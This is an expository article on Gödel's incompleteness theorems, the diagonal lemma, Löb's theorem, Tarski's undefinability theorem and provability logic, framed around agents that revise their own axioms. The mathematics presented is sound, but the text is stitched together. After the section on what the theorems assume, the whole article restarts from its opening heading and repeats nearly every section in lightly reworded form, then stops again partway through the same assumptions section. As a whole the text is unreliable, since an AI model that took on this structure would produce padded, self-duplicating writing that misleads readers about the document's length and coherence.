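# Self-reference and consistency limits for agents that revise their own axioms

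## What is an axiom system, and what can it not prove about itself?

An axiom system is a set of statements that a reasoner accepts without proof, together with rules for deriving further statements from them. Euclid organized geometry this way, and mathematicians today usually base their subject on axioms about sets. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems. Any consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. It also cannot prove that it is free of contradiction.

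A reasoner can change its axioms. Mathematicians have adopted new principles to settle old questions and abandoned principles that led to contradictions, and a machine could do the same by a fixed procedure. Before making such a change, a reasoner would want to know that the new axioms are safe, but Gödel's theorems limit what it can prove about the safety of both its current axioms and the ones it is considering. Logicians, computability theorists and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers) have all worked on this problem, starting from a short chain of definitions and results that was complete by 1955.

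### A small axiom system

A simple axiom system can be built in a language whose basic statements have the form "n is even", one for each number n, with "not" and "if … then" for building longer ones. Its axioms are the ordinary laws of "not" and "if", the statement "0 is even" and, for each n, the statement "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". Its only rule of inference is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by the rule. The statement "4 is even" is a theorem because it is the last entry in this proof: 0 is even; if 0 is even, then 2 is even; 2 is even; if 2 is even, then 4 is even; 4 is even.

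A *theory* is a set of axioms with fixed rules of inference, together with everything provable from them. A theory "proves" a statement if a proof exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Gödel's theorems concern theories for which a program can decide whether a given list of statements is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the program must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly.

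A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. The little theory of even numbers is both, but it is incomplete because it proves neither "3 is even" nor "3 is not even". Its axioms would also hold if every number were even, so they cannot rule out that 3 is even.

If we add "3 is even" as an axiom, the theory becomes unsound because it proves a falsehood. It is still consistent, since all its axioms hold in the imaginary case where every number is even. If we also add "5 is not even", a contradiction follows in one step. The theory is then useless because it can prove any statement B. One of the ordinary laws of logic is "if A, then, if not A, then B", so given proofs of A and not-A, two uses of modus ponens yield B.

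### Axioms, rules and programs

An agent that works from such a theory could alter its axioms, its rules of inference, or the program that applies them. Adding the axiom "1 is not even" settles a statement that had been open. Changing a rule can have subtler effects. If the agent replaces the axioms "if n is even, then n + 2 is even" with a rule for inferring "n + 2 is even" from "n is even", it can still prove that 4 is even. But it can no longer prove "if 3 is even, then 5 is even", because the rule applies only to statements it has already proved. An axiom of the form "if A, then B" generally lets the agent prove more than a rule for inferring B from A. This difference matters again below, where A is a statement about the theory's own proofs.

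The program determines which proofs the agent looks for first, how long it searches and what it does with the results. Rewriting the program to try short proofs first changes when the agent proves that 4 is even, but does not change the theory. A faulty rewrite may make the agent accept statements that have no proof, and then the theory written in its memory no longer describes what it believes. Gödel's theorems are about what the axioms and rules together make provable. They become relevant to the program when the agent asks whether the program will ever output a falsehood, because that is a question about a computation, and arithmetic can express such questions.

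### Peano Arithmetic

Logicians' standard example of a theory with real mathematical content is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (the number plus one), addition, multiplication, equality, and the logical words, including "for all" and "there is". PA is first-order, which means that those two phrases range over natural numbers and never over sets of numbers.

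Seven of its axioms are elementary. Three state that zero is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that every number except zero is a successor. Two give the rules for addition (x + 0 = x, and x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y), and two give the rules for multiplication (x × 0 = 0, and x times the successor of y is x × y + x). These seven make up Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which is surprisingly weak. It proves 0 + 5 = 5, 0 + 6 = 6 and every other equation of that kind, but not that 0 + x = x for all x.

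PA adds an induction axiom for every formula φ(x) of the language: if φ holds of 0, and φ holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can recognize them by their shape. Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be sound. Soundness implies consistency, since a contradiction cannot be true.

### How arithmetic describes proofs

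PA has no words for sentences or proofs, so Gödel represented them as numbers, a step logicians call arithmetization. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which a single number can store as exponents of the primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and so a sequence of numbers, which the same method encodes as one number. Other coding schemes also work, as long as a program can translate in both directions. The code number of A is usually written ⌜A⌝.

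Operations on formulas now become operations on numbers. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a relation between numbers that a program can check. Every such relation has a formula in the language of arithmetic such that, for each pair of numbers, even Q proves that the relation holds if it does and proves that it fails if it does not. Let Prf(x, y) be the formula for the proof relation. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For a theory T, the sentence □A abbreviates T's provability predicate applied to ⌜A⌝, and it states that T proves A. Let ⊥ be some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then Con(T), the sentence ¬□⊥, states that T is consistent.

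The words "there is" make the predicate asymmetric. If A has a proof, T can confirm this by checking the number that codes the proof. If A has no proof, T can rule out each number individually, but it may not be able to prove the general statement that no number codes a proof of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses consistency as an example. For every number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction, but PA does not prove the general statement that no number codes one.

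### The diagonal lemma

The other ingredient of Gödel's argument is a general recipe for self-reference. Let P(x) be any formula with one free variable, for example "x is the code of a provable sentence" or its negation. The *diagonal lemma* provides a sentence D for which

T ⊢ D ↔ P(⌜D⌝),

where "T ⊢" means "T proves". In effect D states that D has the property P.

The construction uses substitution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives it in full. Replacing a formula's variable with a numeral is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic has a formula for it. Let B(x) be the formula "the result of substituting the number x into the formula whose code is x has the property P". B(x) has a code of its own, k. Let D be the sentence B(k), which states that the result of substituting k into the formula with code k has the property P. The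 formula with code k is B(x), and substituting k into it gives B(k), which is D. T can prove each step of this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to the statement that D has the property P.

The same trick works in English. The lecture page *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* takes a phrase about substituting a text into itself and substitutes the phrase into itself. The resulting sentence refers to itself without containing its own quotation, which would be impossible because the sentence would have to be longer than itself.

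The lemma guarantees that D and P(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent, but not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it can be misleading to speak of sentences that describe themselves. The proofs below use only the equivalence.

Applying the lemma to "x is not provable in T" gives the Gödel sentence G, with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, the proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove □G. By the equivalence, T would then prove ¬G and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that T does not prove ¬G either. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which consistency is enough. Together these results make up the first incompleteness theorem.

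Although G is unprovable in T, an agent can adopt it as an axiom, which makes it trivially provable in the new theory, T + G. But T + G is a theory of the same kind, with its own provability predicate and its own Gödel sentence.

### Three conditions and Löb's theorem

Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the opposite sort of sentence. What of a sentence H for which T ⊢ H ↔ □H, one that asserts its own provability? Is it provable? The obvious argument gets nowhere: if H is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false, and neither case is absurd. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that every such sentence is provable, and he did so by way of a much more general theorem. In the process he reduced the facts that one needs about provability to a few conditions. In modern notation, for all sentences A and B:

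- (D1) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- (D2) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (D3) T ⊢ □A → □□A.

These are the *derivability conditions*. (The numbering varies, and some authors exchange D2 and D3.) D1 is the point about checking a given proof. D2 states that provability respects modus ponens. A proof of A → B and a proof of A can be combined into a proof of B, and T contains enough arithmetic to prove that this works. D3, which takes the most work to prove, is D1 stated inside T. It says that T proves that whenever A has a proof, the check of that proof can itself be written out as a proof. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes D3 as an internal version of the fact that true existential statements of a simple kind are always provable.

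By Löb's theorem, if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A. To prove this, we first assume that T ⊢ □A → A.

1. T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B. This is the diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then A".
2. T ⊢ B → (□B → A). This is one direction of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)), by D1 from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), by D2 from line 3.
5. T ⊢ □(□B → A) → (□□B → □A), which is an instance of D2.
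6. T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), by logic from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □B → □□B, which is D3.
8. T ⊢ □B → □A, by logic from lines 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ □B → A, from line 8 and the assumption that T ⊢ □A → A.
10. T ⊢ B, from line 9 and the other direction of line 1.
11. T ⊢ □B, by D1 from line 10.
12. T ⊢ A, by modus ponens from lines 9 and 11.

The assumption that T proves □A → A is used only at line 9, and the earlier lines hold for any A, true or false. Löb pointed out that the same pattern produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Any statement can be proved this way, without using the word "not". The argument works for truth because everyone grants, for every A, that if A is true then A. For provability in T, it stops at line 9 unless T already proves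 □A → A for that particular A.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question, since T ⊢ □H → H for his sentence H, and so T ⊢ H. (Löb credited the general form of the theorem to the journal's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.) The theorem also limits what a reasoner can prove about its own axioms. The *reflection principle* for T is the statement that whatever T proves is true, or, written in T's own language, the collection of all sentences □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only when it already proves A, and then the conditional gives no new information. If T does not prove A, it also cannot prove that A would be true if T proved it.

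Suppose the agent adopts a rule that lets it infer A once it has proved □A. If T proves no false statement about the existence of proofs, this rule adds no theorems, because whenever T proves □A, A already has a proof. By contrast, adding □A → A as an axiom always makes the theory stronger if T does not prove A.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T ⊢ Con(T), then T ⊢ ⊥, which means that a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

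Conversely, the forum post *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* derives Löb's theorem by applying the second incompleteness theorem to the theory T + ¬A. If T proves □A → A, then T + ¬A proves ¬□A, which says that T does not prove A. This is equivalent to saying that T + ¬A is consistent, so T + ¬A proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬A is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

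Gödel's own proof of the second incompleteness theorem used the first. The argument that G is unprovable if T is consistent is elementary enough to carry out in T, so T ⊢ Con(T) → G. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G, which a consistent T does not. Gödel sketched this proof in 1931 and promised the details in a second paper, but that paper never appeared, according to *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024). David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first complete proof in 1939.

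Programs have since checked the proof line by line. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) does this for both theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) describes using the language model Claude to turn lecture notes from 1963, which contained typos and gaps, into a checked proof for a system of recursive arithmetic. There is no serious doubt about the theorem, but there is disagreement about what it means.

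T also proves the converse, that G implies Con(T), so the Gödel sentence and the consistency statement are provably equivalent in T. This is notable because Con(T), unlike G, is not built by a diagonal construction. It is an ordinary claim that no number has a certain arithmetical property.

Provability logic, or GL, describes what a theory can prove about its own provability in statements built only from □ and the basic logical connectives. It has the distribution law D2 and a formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A, as axioms. Its rules are modus ponens and a rule that derives □A from any theorem A. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures exactly the general laws of this kind that PA proves, and a program can decide whether any proposed law is among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same logic fits every theory that contains a certain weak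 arithmetic and proves no false existential statements of the simplest sort, provided that □ stands for provability in that theory. An agent that strengthens its axioms without introducing errors will therefore prove more about numbers and about its earlier theories, but the general laws it can prove about provability in its new theory will be the same.

### Truth

Alfred Tarski's theorem also follows from the diagonal lemma, and people often confuse it with Gödel's. It states that a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic has no truth predicate, meaning no formula Tr(x) in T's own language such that T ⊢ Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. If T had one, applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not true" would give a sentence L, the liar sentence from the ancient paradox, with T ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). T would also prove L ↔ Tr(⌜L⌝), which contradicts the first equivalence, so T would be inconsistent.

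The provability predicate, by contrast, exists as a formula, but it lacks the law □A → A, the direction of Tarski's equivalence that would allow a step from "A has a proof" to A. Tarski's theorem also needs much weaker assumptions. It uses none of the derivability conditions, and it does not require that a program be able to list the axioms. It applies even to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which, taken as a theory, has no truth predicate in its own language. Salehi (2015), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, argues that Tarski's result is Gödel's first theorem with definable sets in place of sets that a program can list. This roughly matches the history. Gödel found in 1930 that arithmetic cannot define its own truths while he was trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory. He then recast his argument in terms of provability,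 partly because many philosophers around him distrusted the notion of truth.

An agent that wants to vouch for its axioms can write the single sentence Con(T), but it cannot write "every theorem of T is true" as a single sentence in T's language, because that requires a truth predicate, which the language lacks. The reflection principle is therefore an infinite collection of sentences, one for each A. To state the principle as a single sentence, the agent must extend its language, and the extended language will again lack a predicate for its own truths.

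### What the theorems assume

The second incompleteness theorem assumes that T is consistent, that a program can list its axioms, that it contains enough arithmetic, and that □ is a standard provability predicate. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Palalansoukî, 2024) announced a Lean version that makes the conditions on axioms and arithmetic exact. The axioms must be defined in a way that makes membership decidable, and T must extend IΣ₁, which is Q with induction only for formulas that assert that a number with some easily checked property exists.

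The incompleteness theorems apply to theories whose axioms a program can list. A theory that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is complete, consistent and sound, but no program can list its axioms, so no mechanical reasoner could use it. When an agent keeps revising its axioms, the ones it holds at any given moment are a list that a program produced, so the theorems apply. They need not apply to the set of beliefs it would settle on after endless revision, because that set may be one that no program can list.

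Q contains enough arithmetic for the first theorem. The usual proofs of the second need a little more, because T must be able to prove general statements about proofs. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) places the derivability conditions at IΣ₁ and, with ordinary codings, at a still weaker theory. The threshold is low, but some interesting theories fall below it. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete, and so is the first-order theory of the real numbers, which looks richer than arithmetic but cannot define the whole numbers. A few deliberately weakened theories even prove their own consistency. Adding axioms does not exempt a theory from the theorems. Set theory is subject to them because one can translate arithmetic into it, and so is every consistent extension of set theory whose axioms a program can list.

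The hypothesis about the provability predicate is the least obvious, and Rosser's work shows why it is needed. Say that A is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number proves ¬A. In a consistent theory, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones, because no provable sentence has a provable negation. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code number n, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if its code were no larger than n. PA can prove, by checking each of the finitely many cases, that there is no such proof. This argument does not rule out a proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than n.

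Two provability predicates can pick out the same sentences even though PA proves the consistency statement built from one and not the other. Logicians following Solomon Feferman call the second incompleteness theorem intensional because its truth depends on how one describes the set of provable sentences, as well as on which sentences are in it. A Rosser predicate always satisfies D1, so by Löb's argument it must violate D2 or D3. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) cites one that satisfies D3. The form of the consistency statement also matters. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) distinguishes several ways of writing it, which are not equivalent for unusual predicates. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs Rosser predicates that meet even the original conditions of Hilbert and Bernays, and concludes that some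 sets of conditions do not suffice for some versions of the theorem.

I think the Rosser example is evidence that the second theorem is not an artefact of notation. An agent that proves its "Rosser consistency" has learned nothing about whether its axioms contradict each other. The standard consistency sentence does express what the agent wanted to know, but the agent cannot prove it.

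## What is an axiom system, and what can it not prove about itself?

An axiom system is a set of statements that a reasoner accepts without proof, together with rules for deriving further statements from them. Euclid organized geometry this way, and mathematicians today usually build on axioms about sets. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems. Any consistent (contradiction-free) system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, can neither prove nor disprove some statements about arithmetic. It also cannot prove its own consistency.

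A reasoner can change its axioms. Mathematicians have adopted new principles to settle old questions and dropped principles that led to contradictions, and a machine could do the same by a fixed procedure. Before making such a change, a reasoner would want to know that the new axioms are safe, but Gödel's theorems limit what it can prove about the safety of both its current axioms and the ones it is considering. Logicians, computability theorists and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers) have all worked on this problem, starting from a short chain of definitions and results that was complete by 1955.

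### A small axiom system

One simple axiom system uses a language whose simplest statements have the form "n is even", one for each number n, with "not" and "if … then" for building longer ones. Its axioms are the ordinary laws of "not" and "if", the statement "0 is even" and, for each n, the statement "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". Its only rule of inference is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by the rule, and the last entry is a theorem. For example, this list proves that 4 is even: 0 is even; if 0 is even, then 2 is even; 2 is even; if 2 is even, then 4 is even; 4 is even.

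A *theory* is a set of axioms, with fixed rules of inference, and everything provable from them. A theory "proves" a statement if a proof exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Gödel's theorems concern theories whose proofs a program can check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the program must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly, which lets it decide whether a list of statements is a proof.

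A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. The little theory of even numbers is both. It is also incomplete, because it proves neither "3 is even" nor "3 is not even". Its axioms would still hold if every number were even, so they do not rule out 3 being even.

If we add "3 is even" as an axiom, the theory proves a falsehood, so it is unsound. It is still consistent, because all its axioms hold in the imaginary case where every number is even. If we also add "5 is not even", a contradiction follows in one step. The theory is then useless, because it can prove any statement B. One of the ordinary laws of logic is "if A, then, if not A, then B", so given proofs of A and not-A, two uses of modus ponens prove B.

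### Axioms, rules and programs

An agent that works from such a theory could change its axioms, its rules of inference, or the program that applies them. Adding the axiom "1 is not even" settles a statement that the theory could neither prove nor disprove. Changing a rule can have a subtler effect. Suppose the agent replaces the axioms "if n is even, then n + 2 is even" with a rule that infers "n + 2 is even" from "n is even". It can still prove that 4 is even, but it can no longer prove "if 3 is even, then 5 is even", because the rule applies only to statements that have already been proved. An axiom of the form "if A, then B" generally lets the agent prove more than a rule that infers B from A. This difference matters again below, where A is a statement about the theory's own proofs.

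The program determines which proofs the agent looks for first, how long it searches and what it does with the results. Rewriting it to try short proofs first changes when the agent proves that 4 is even, but doesn't change the theory. If the rewrite is faulty, the agent may accept statements that have no proof, in which case the theory stored in its memory no longer describes what it accepts. Gödel's theorems are about what the axioms and rules together make provable. They apply to the program when the agent asks whether the program will ever output a falsehood, because that is a question about a computation, and arithmetic can express such questions.

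### Peano Arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is logicians' standard example of a theory with real mathematical content. Its language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (the number plus one), addition, multiplication, equality, and the logical words, including "for all" and "there is". PA is a first-order theory, which means those two phrases range over numbers and never over sets of numbers.

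Seven of its axioms state elementary facts. Zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. Two equations give the rules for addition (x + 0 = x, and adding the successor of y gives the successor of x + y), and two more give the rules for multiplication (x × 0 = 0, and multiplying x by the successor of y gives x × y + x). These seven axioms alone make up Robinson arithmetic, or Q. Q is too weak to prove that 0 + x = x for all x, although it proves the equation for each specific number, such as 0 + 5 = 5.

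PA adds an induction axiom for every formula φ(x) of the language: if φ holds of 0, and φ holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can recognize them by their shape. Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is sound. Soundness implies consistency, since a contradiction cannot be true.

### How arithmetic describes proofs

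PA has no symbols for sentences or proofs, so Gödel encoded both as numbers, a step logicians call arithmetization. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be stored as the exponents of successive primes in the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it becomes a sequence of numbers, which can be encoded as one number in the same way. Other coding schemes also work, provided that a program can translate in both directions. The code number of a formula A is usually written ⌜A⌝.

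Operations on formulas now become operations on numbers, and "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a relation between numbers that a program can check. For every such relation, there is a formula in the language of arithmetic such that, for each pair of numbers, even Q proves the formula if the relation holds and proves its negation if it does not. Let Prf(x, y) be the formula for the proof relation. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For a theory T, □A is the sentence obtained by applying T's provability predicate to ⌜A⌝, and it states that T proves A. Let ⊥ be some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then Con(T), the sentence ¬□⊥, states that T is consistent.

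The provability predicate is asymmetric because it says "there is" a number that codes a proof. If A has a proof, T can confirm this by checking the number that codes it. If A has no proof, T can prove of each number that it does not code one, but may not be able to prove the general statement that no number does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* illustrates this gap with consistency. For every number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction, but PA does not prove the single statement that this holds for all n.

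### The diagonal lemma

The other ingredient of Gödel's argument is a general recipe for self-reference. Let P(x) be any formula with one free variable, for example "x is the code of a provable sentence" or its negation. The *diagonal lemma* provides a sentence D for which

T ⊢ D ↔ P(⌜D⌝),

where "T ⊢" means "T proves". In effect D states that D has the property P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the full construction, which relies on substitution. Replacing a formula's variable with a numeral is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic has a formula for it. Let B(x) be the formula "the result of substituting the number x into the formula whose code is x has the property P". B(x) has a code too; call it k. Let D be the sentence B(k). D states that the result of substituting k into the formula with code k has the property P. But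 the formula with code k is B(x), and substituting k into it gives B(k), which is D. T can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to the statement that D has the property P.

The lecture page *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* shows that the same trick works in English if one takes a phrase about substituting a text into itself and substitutes that phrase into itself. No sentence has to contain its own quotation, which would be impossible because the sentence would have to be longer than itself.

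The lemma guarantees only that D and P(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent, which is weaker than having the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that talk of sentences describing themselves can mislead. The proofs below use only the equivalence.

Applying the lemma to "x is not provable in T" gives the Gödel sentence G, with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proved G. That proof can be checked in T, so T would also prove □G. By the equivalence, T would then prove ¬G as well as G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it states exactly that. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that T does not prove ¬G either. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which consistency alone is enough. Together these results make up the first incompleteness theorem.

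Although G is unprovable in T, an agent can adopt it as an axiom, which makes it trivially provable in the new theory T + G. But T + G is another theory of the same kind, with its own provability predicate and Gödel sentence.

### Three conditions and Löb's theorem

Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the opposite sort of sentence. What of a sentence H for which T ⊢ H ↔ □H, one that asserts its own provability? Is it provable? The obvious argument gets nowhere: if H is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false, and neither case is absurd. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that every such sentence is provable, and he did so by way of a much more general theorem. In the process he reduced the facts that one needs about provability to a few conditions. In modern notation, for all sentences A and B:

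- (D1) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- (D2) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (D3) T ⊢ □A → □□A.

These are the *derivability conditions*. (Numbering varies, and some authors swap D2 and D3.) D1 is the point about checking a given proof. D2 states that provability respects modus ponens. One can combine a proof of A → B with a proof of A to get a proof of B, and T contains enough arithmetic to prove this. D3, which takes the most work to establish, is D1 stated inside T. It says that T proves that whenever A has a proof, one can write out the check of that proof as a further proof. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes D3 as an internal version of the fact that true existential statements of a simple kind are always provable.

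By Löb's theorem, if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A. The proof starts by assuming that T ⊢ □A → A.

1. T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B. This is the diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then A".
2. T ⊢ B → (□B → A). This is one direction of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)), by D1 from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), by D2 from line 3.
5. T ⊢ □(□B → A) → (□□B → □A), which is an instance of D2.
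6. T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), by logic from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □B → □□B, which is D3.
8. T ⊢ □B → □A, by logic from lines 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ □B → A, from line 8 and the assumption that T ⊢ □A → A.
10. T ⊢ B, from line 9 and the other direction of line 1.
11. T ⊢ □B, by D1 from line 10.
12. T ⊢ A, by modus ponens from lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses the assumption that T proves □A → A only at line 9. Everything before that line holds for any A, true or false. Löb pointed out that the same pattern produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Any statement can be proved this way, without using the word "not". The argument works for truth because everyone grants, for every A, that if A is true then A. When provability in T replaces truth, the argument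 stops at line 9 unless T already proves □A → A for that particular A.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question, since T ⊢ □H → H for his sentence and so T ⊢ H. (Löb credited the general form of the theorem to the journal's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.) The theorem also limits what a reasoner can prove about its own axioms. The *reflection principle* for T states that whatever T proves is true. In T's own language, it is the collection of all sentences □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only when it already proves A, and then the conditional gives no new information. If T does not prove A, it also cannot prove that A would be true if T proved it.

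Suppose the agent adopts a rule that lets it infer A once it has proved □A. If T proves no false statement about the existence of proofs, this rule adds no theorems, because whenever T proves □A, □A is true and A already has a proof. But adding □A → A as an axiom always makes the theory stronger if T does not prove A.

### The second incompleteness theorem

When A is ⊥ in Löb's theorem, the sentence □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(T). So if T ⊢ Con(T), then T ⊢ ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

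One can also derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem. The forum post *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* treats Löb's theorem as the second incompleteness theorem for the theory T + ¬A. If T proves □A → A, then T + ¬A proves ¬□A, the statement that T does not prove A. T + ¬A can also prove that if T does not prove A, then T + ¬A is consistent. So T + ¬A proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

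Gödel derived his second incompleteness theorem from his first. The proof that G is unprovable if T is consistent is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T ⊢ Con(T) → G. A consistent T therefore cannot prove Con(T), because it would then also prove G. Gödel sketched this argument in 1931 and promised the details in a second paper, but that paper never appeared, as *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) recounts. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

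Several groups have since had computers check the proof line by line. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, did so for both theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) describes an experiment that used the language model Claude to turn lecture notes from 1963, which contained typos and gaps, into a checked proof for a system of recursive arithmetic. There is no serious doubt about the theorem, but there is disagreement about what it means.

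T also proves the converse, that G implies Con(T), so the Gödel sentence and the consistency statement are provably equivalent in T. This holds even though G comes from a diagonal construction and Con(T) is an ordinary claim that no number has a certain arithmetical property.

Provability logic, or GL, is a complete account of the general laws a theory can prove about its own provability, if those laws are written using only □ and the basic logical connectives. GL adds the distribution law D2 and a formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A, to ordinary propositional logic. Its rules are modus ponens and a rule for inferring □A once A is a theorem. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL yields exactly the laws of this kind that PA proves, and a program can decide whether any proposed law is among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL also fits every theory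 that contains a certain weak arithmetic and proves no false existential statements of the simplest sort, provided that □ stands for provability in that theory. An agent that strengthens its axioms without introducing errors will therefore prove more about numbers and about its earlier theories, but the general laws of its own provability will stay the same.

### Truth

Alfred Tarski's theorem also comes from the diagonal lemma, and people often confuse it with Gödel's. A truth predicate for T would be a formula Tr(x) in T's own language such that T ⊢ Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. By Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic has no such formula. If T had one, applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not true" would give a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), which is the liar sentence of the ancient paradox. But T would also prove L ↔ Tr(⌜L⌝), so T would be inconsistent.

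The provability predicate, by contrast, exists as a formula, but it lacks the law □A → A, which would allow the step from "A has a proof" to A. Tarski's theorem also assumes much less, since it uses none of the derivability conditions and does not require that a program be able to list the axioms. Even the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, taken as a theory, has no truth predicate in its own language. Salehi (2015), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, argues that Tarski's result is Gödel's first theorem with definability in place of computability. The history fits this reading. Gödel found in 1930 that arithmetic cannot define its own truths while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory. He then recast his argument without the notion of truth, which many philosophers around him distrusted.

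An agent that wants to vouch for its axioms can write Con(T) as a single sentence in T's language, but it cannot do the same for "every theorem of T is true", because that would require a truth predicate, which T's language lacks. The reflection principle is therefore an infinite collection of sentences, one for each A. To state it as a single sentence, the agent must extend its language, and the extended language will again lack a predicate for its own truths.

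### What the theorems assume

The second incompleteness theorem assumes that T is consistent, that a program can list T's axioms, that T contains enough arithmetic, and that □ is a standard provability predicate. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Palalansoukî, 2024) announced a Lean version that makes the conditions on the axioms and the arithmetic exact. T's axioms must be defined in a way that lets a program decide whether any given sentence is an axiom, and T must extend IΣ₁, which is Q with induction only for formulas that assert the existence of a number with some easily checked property.

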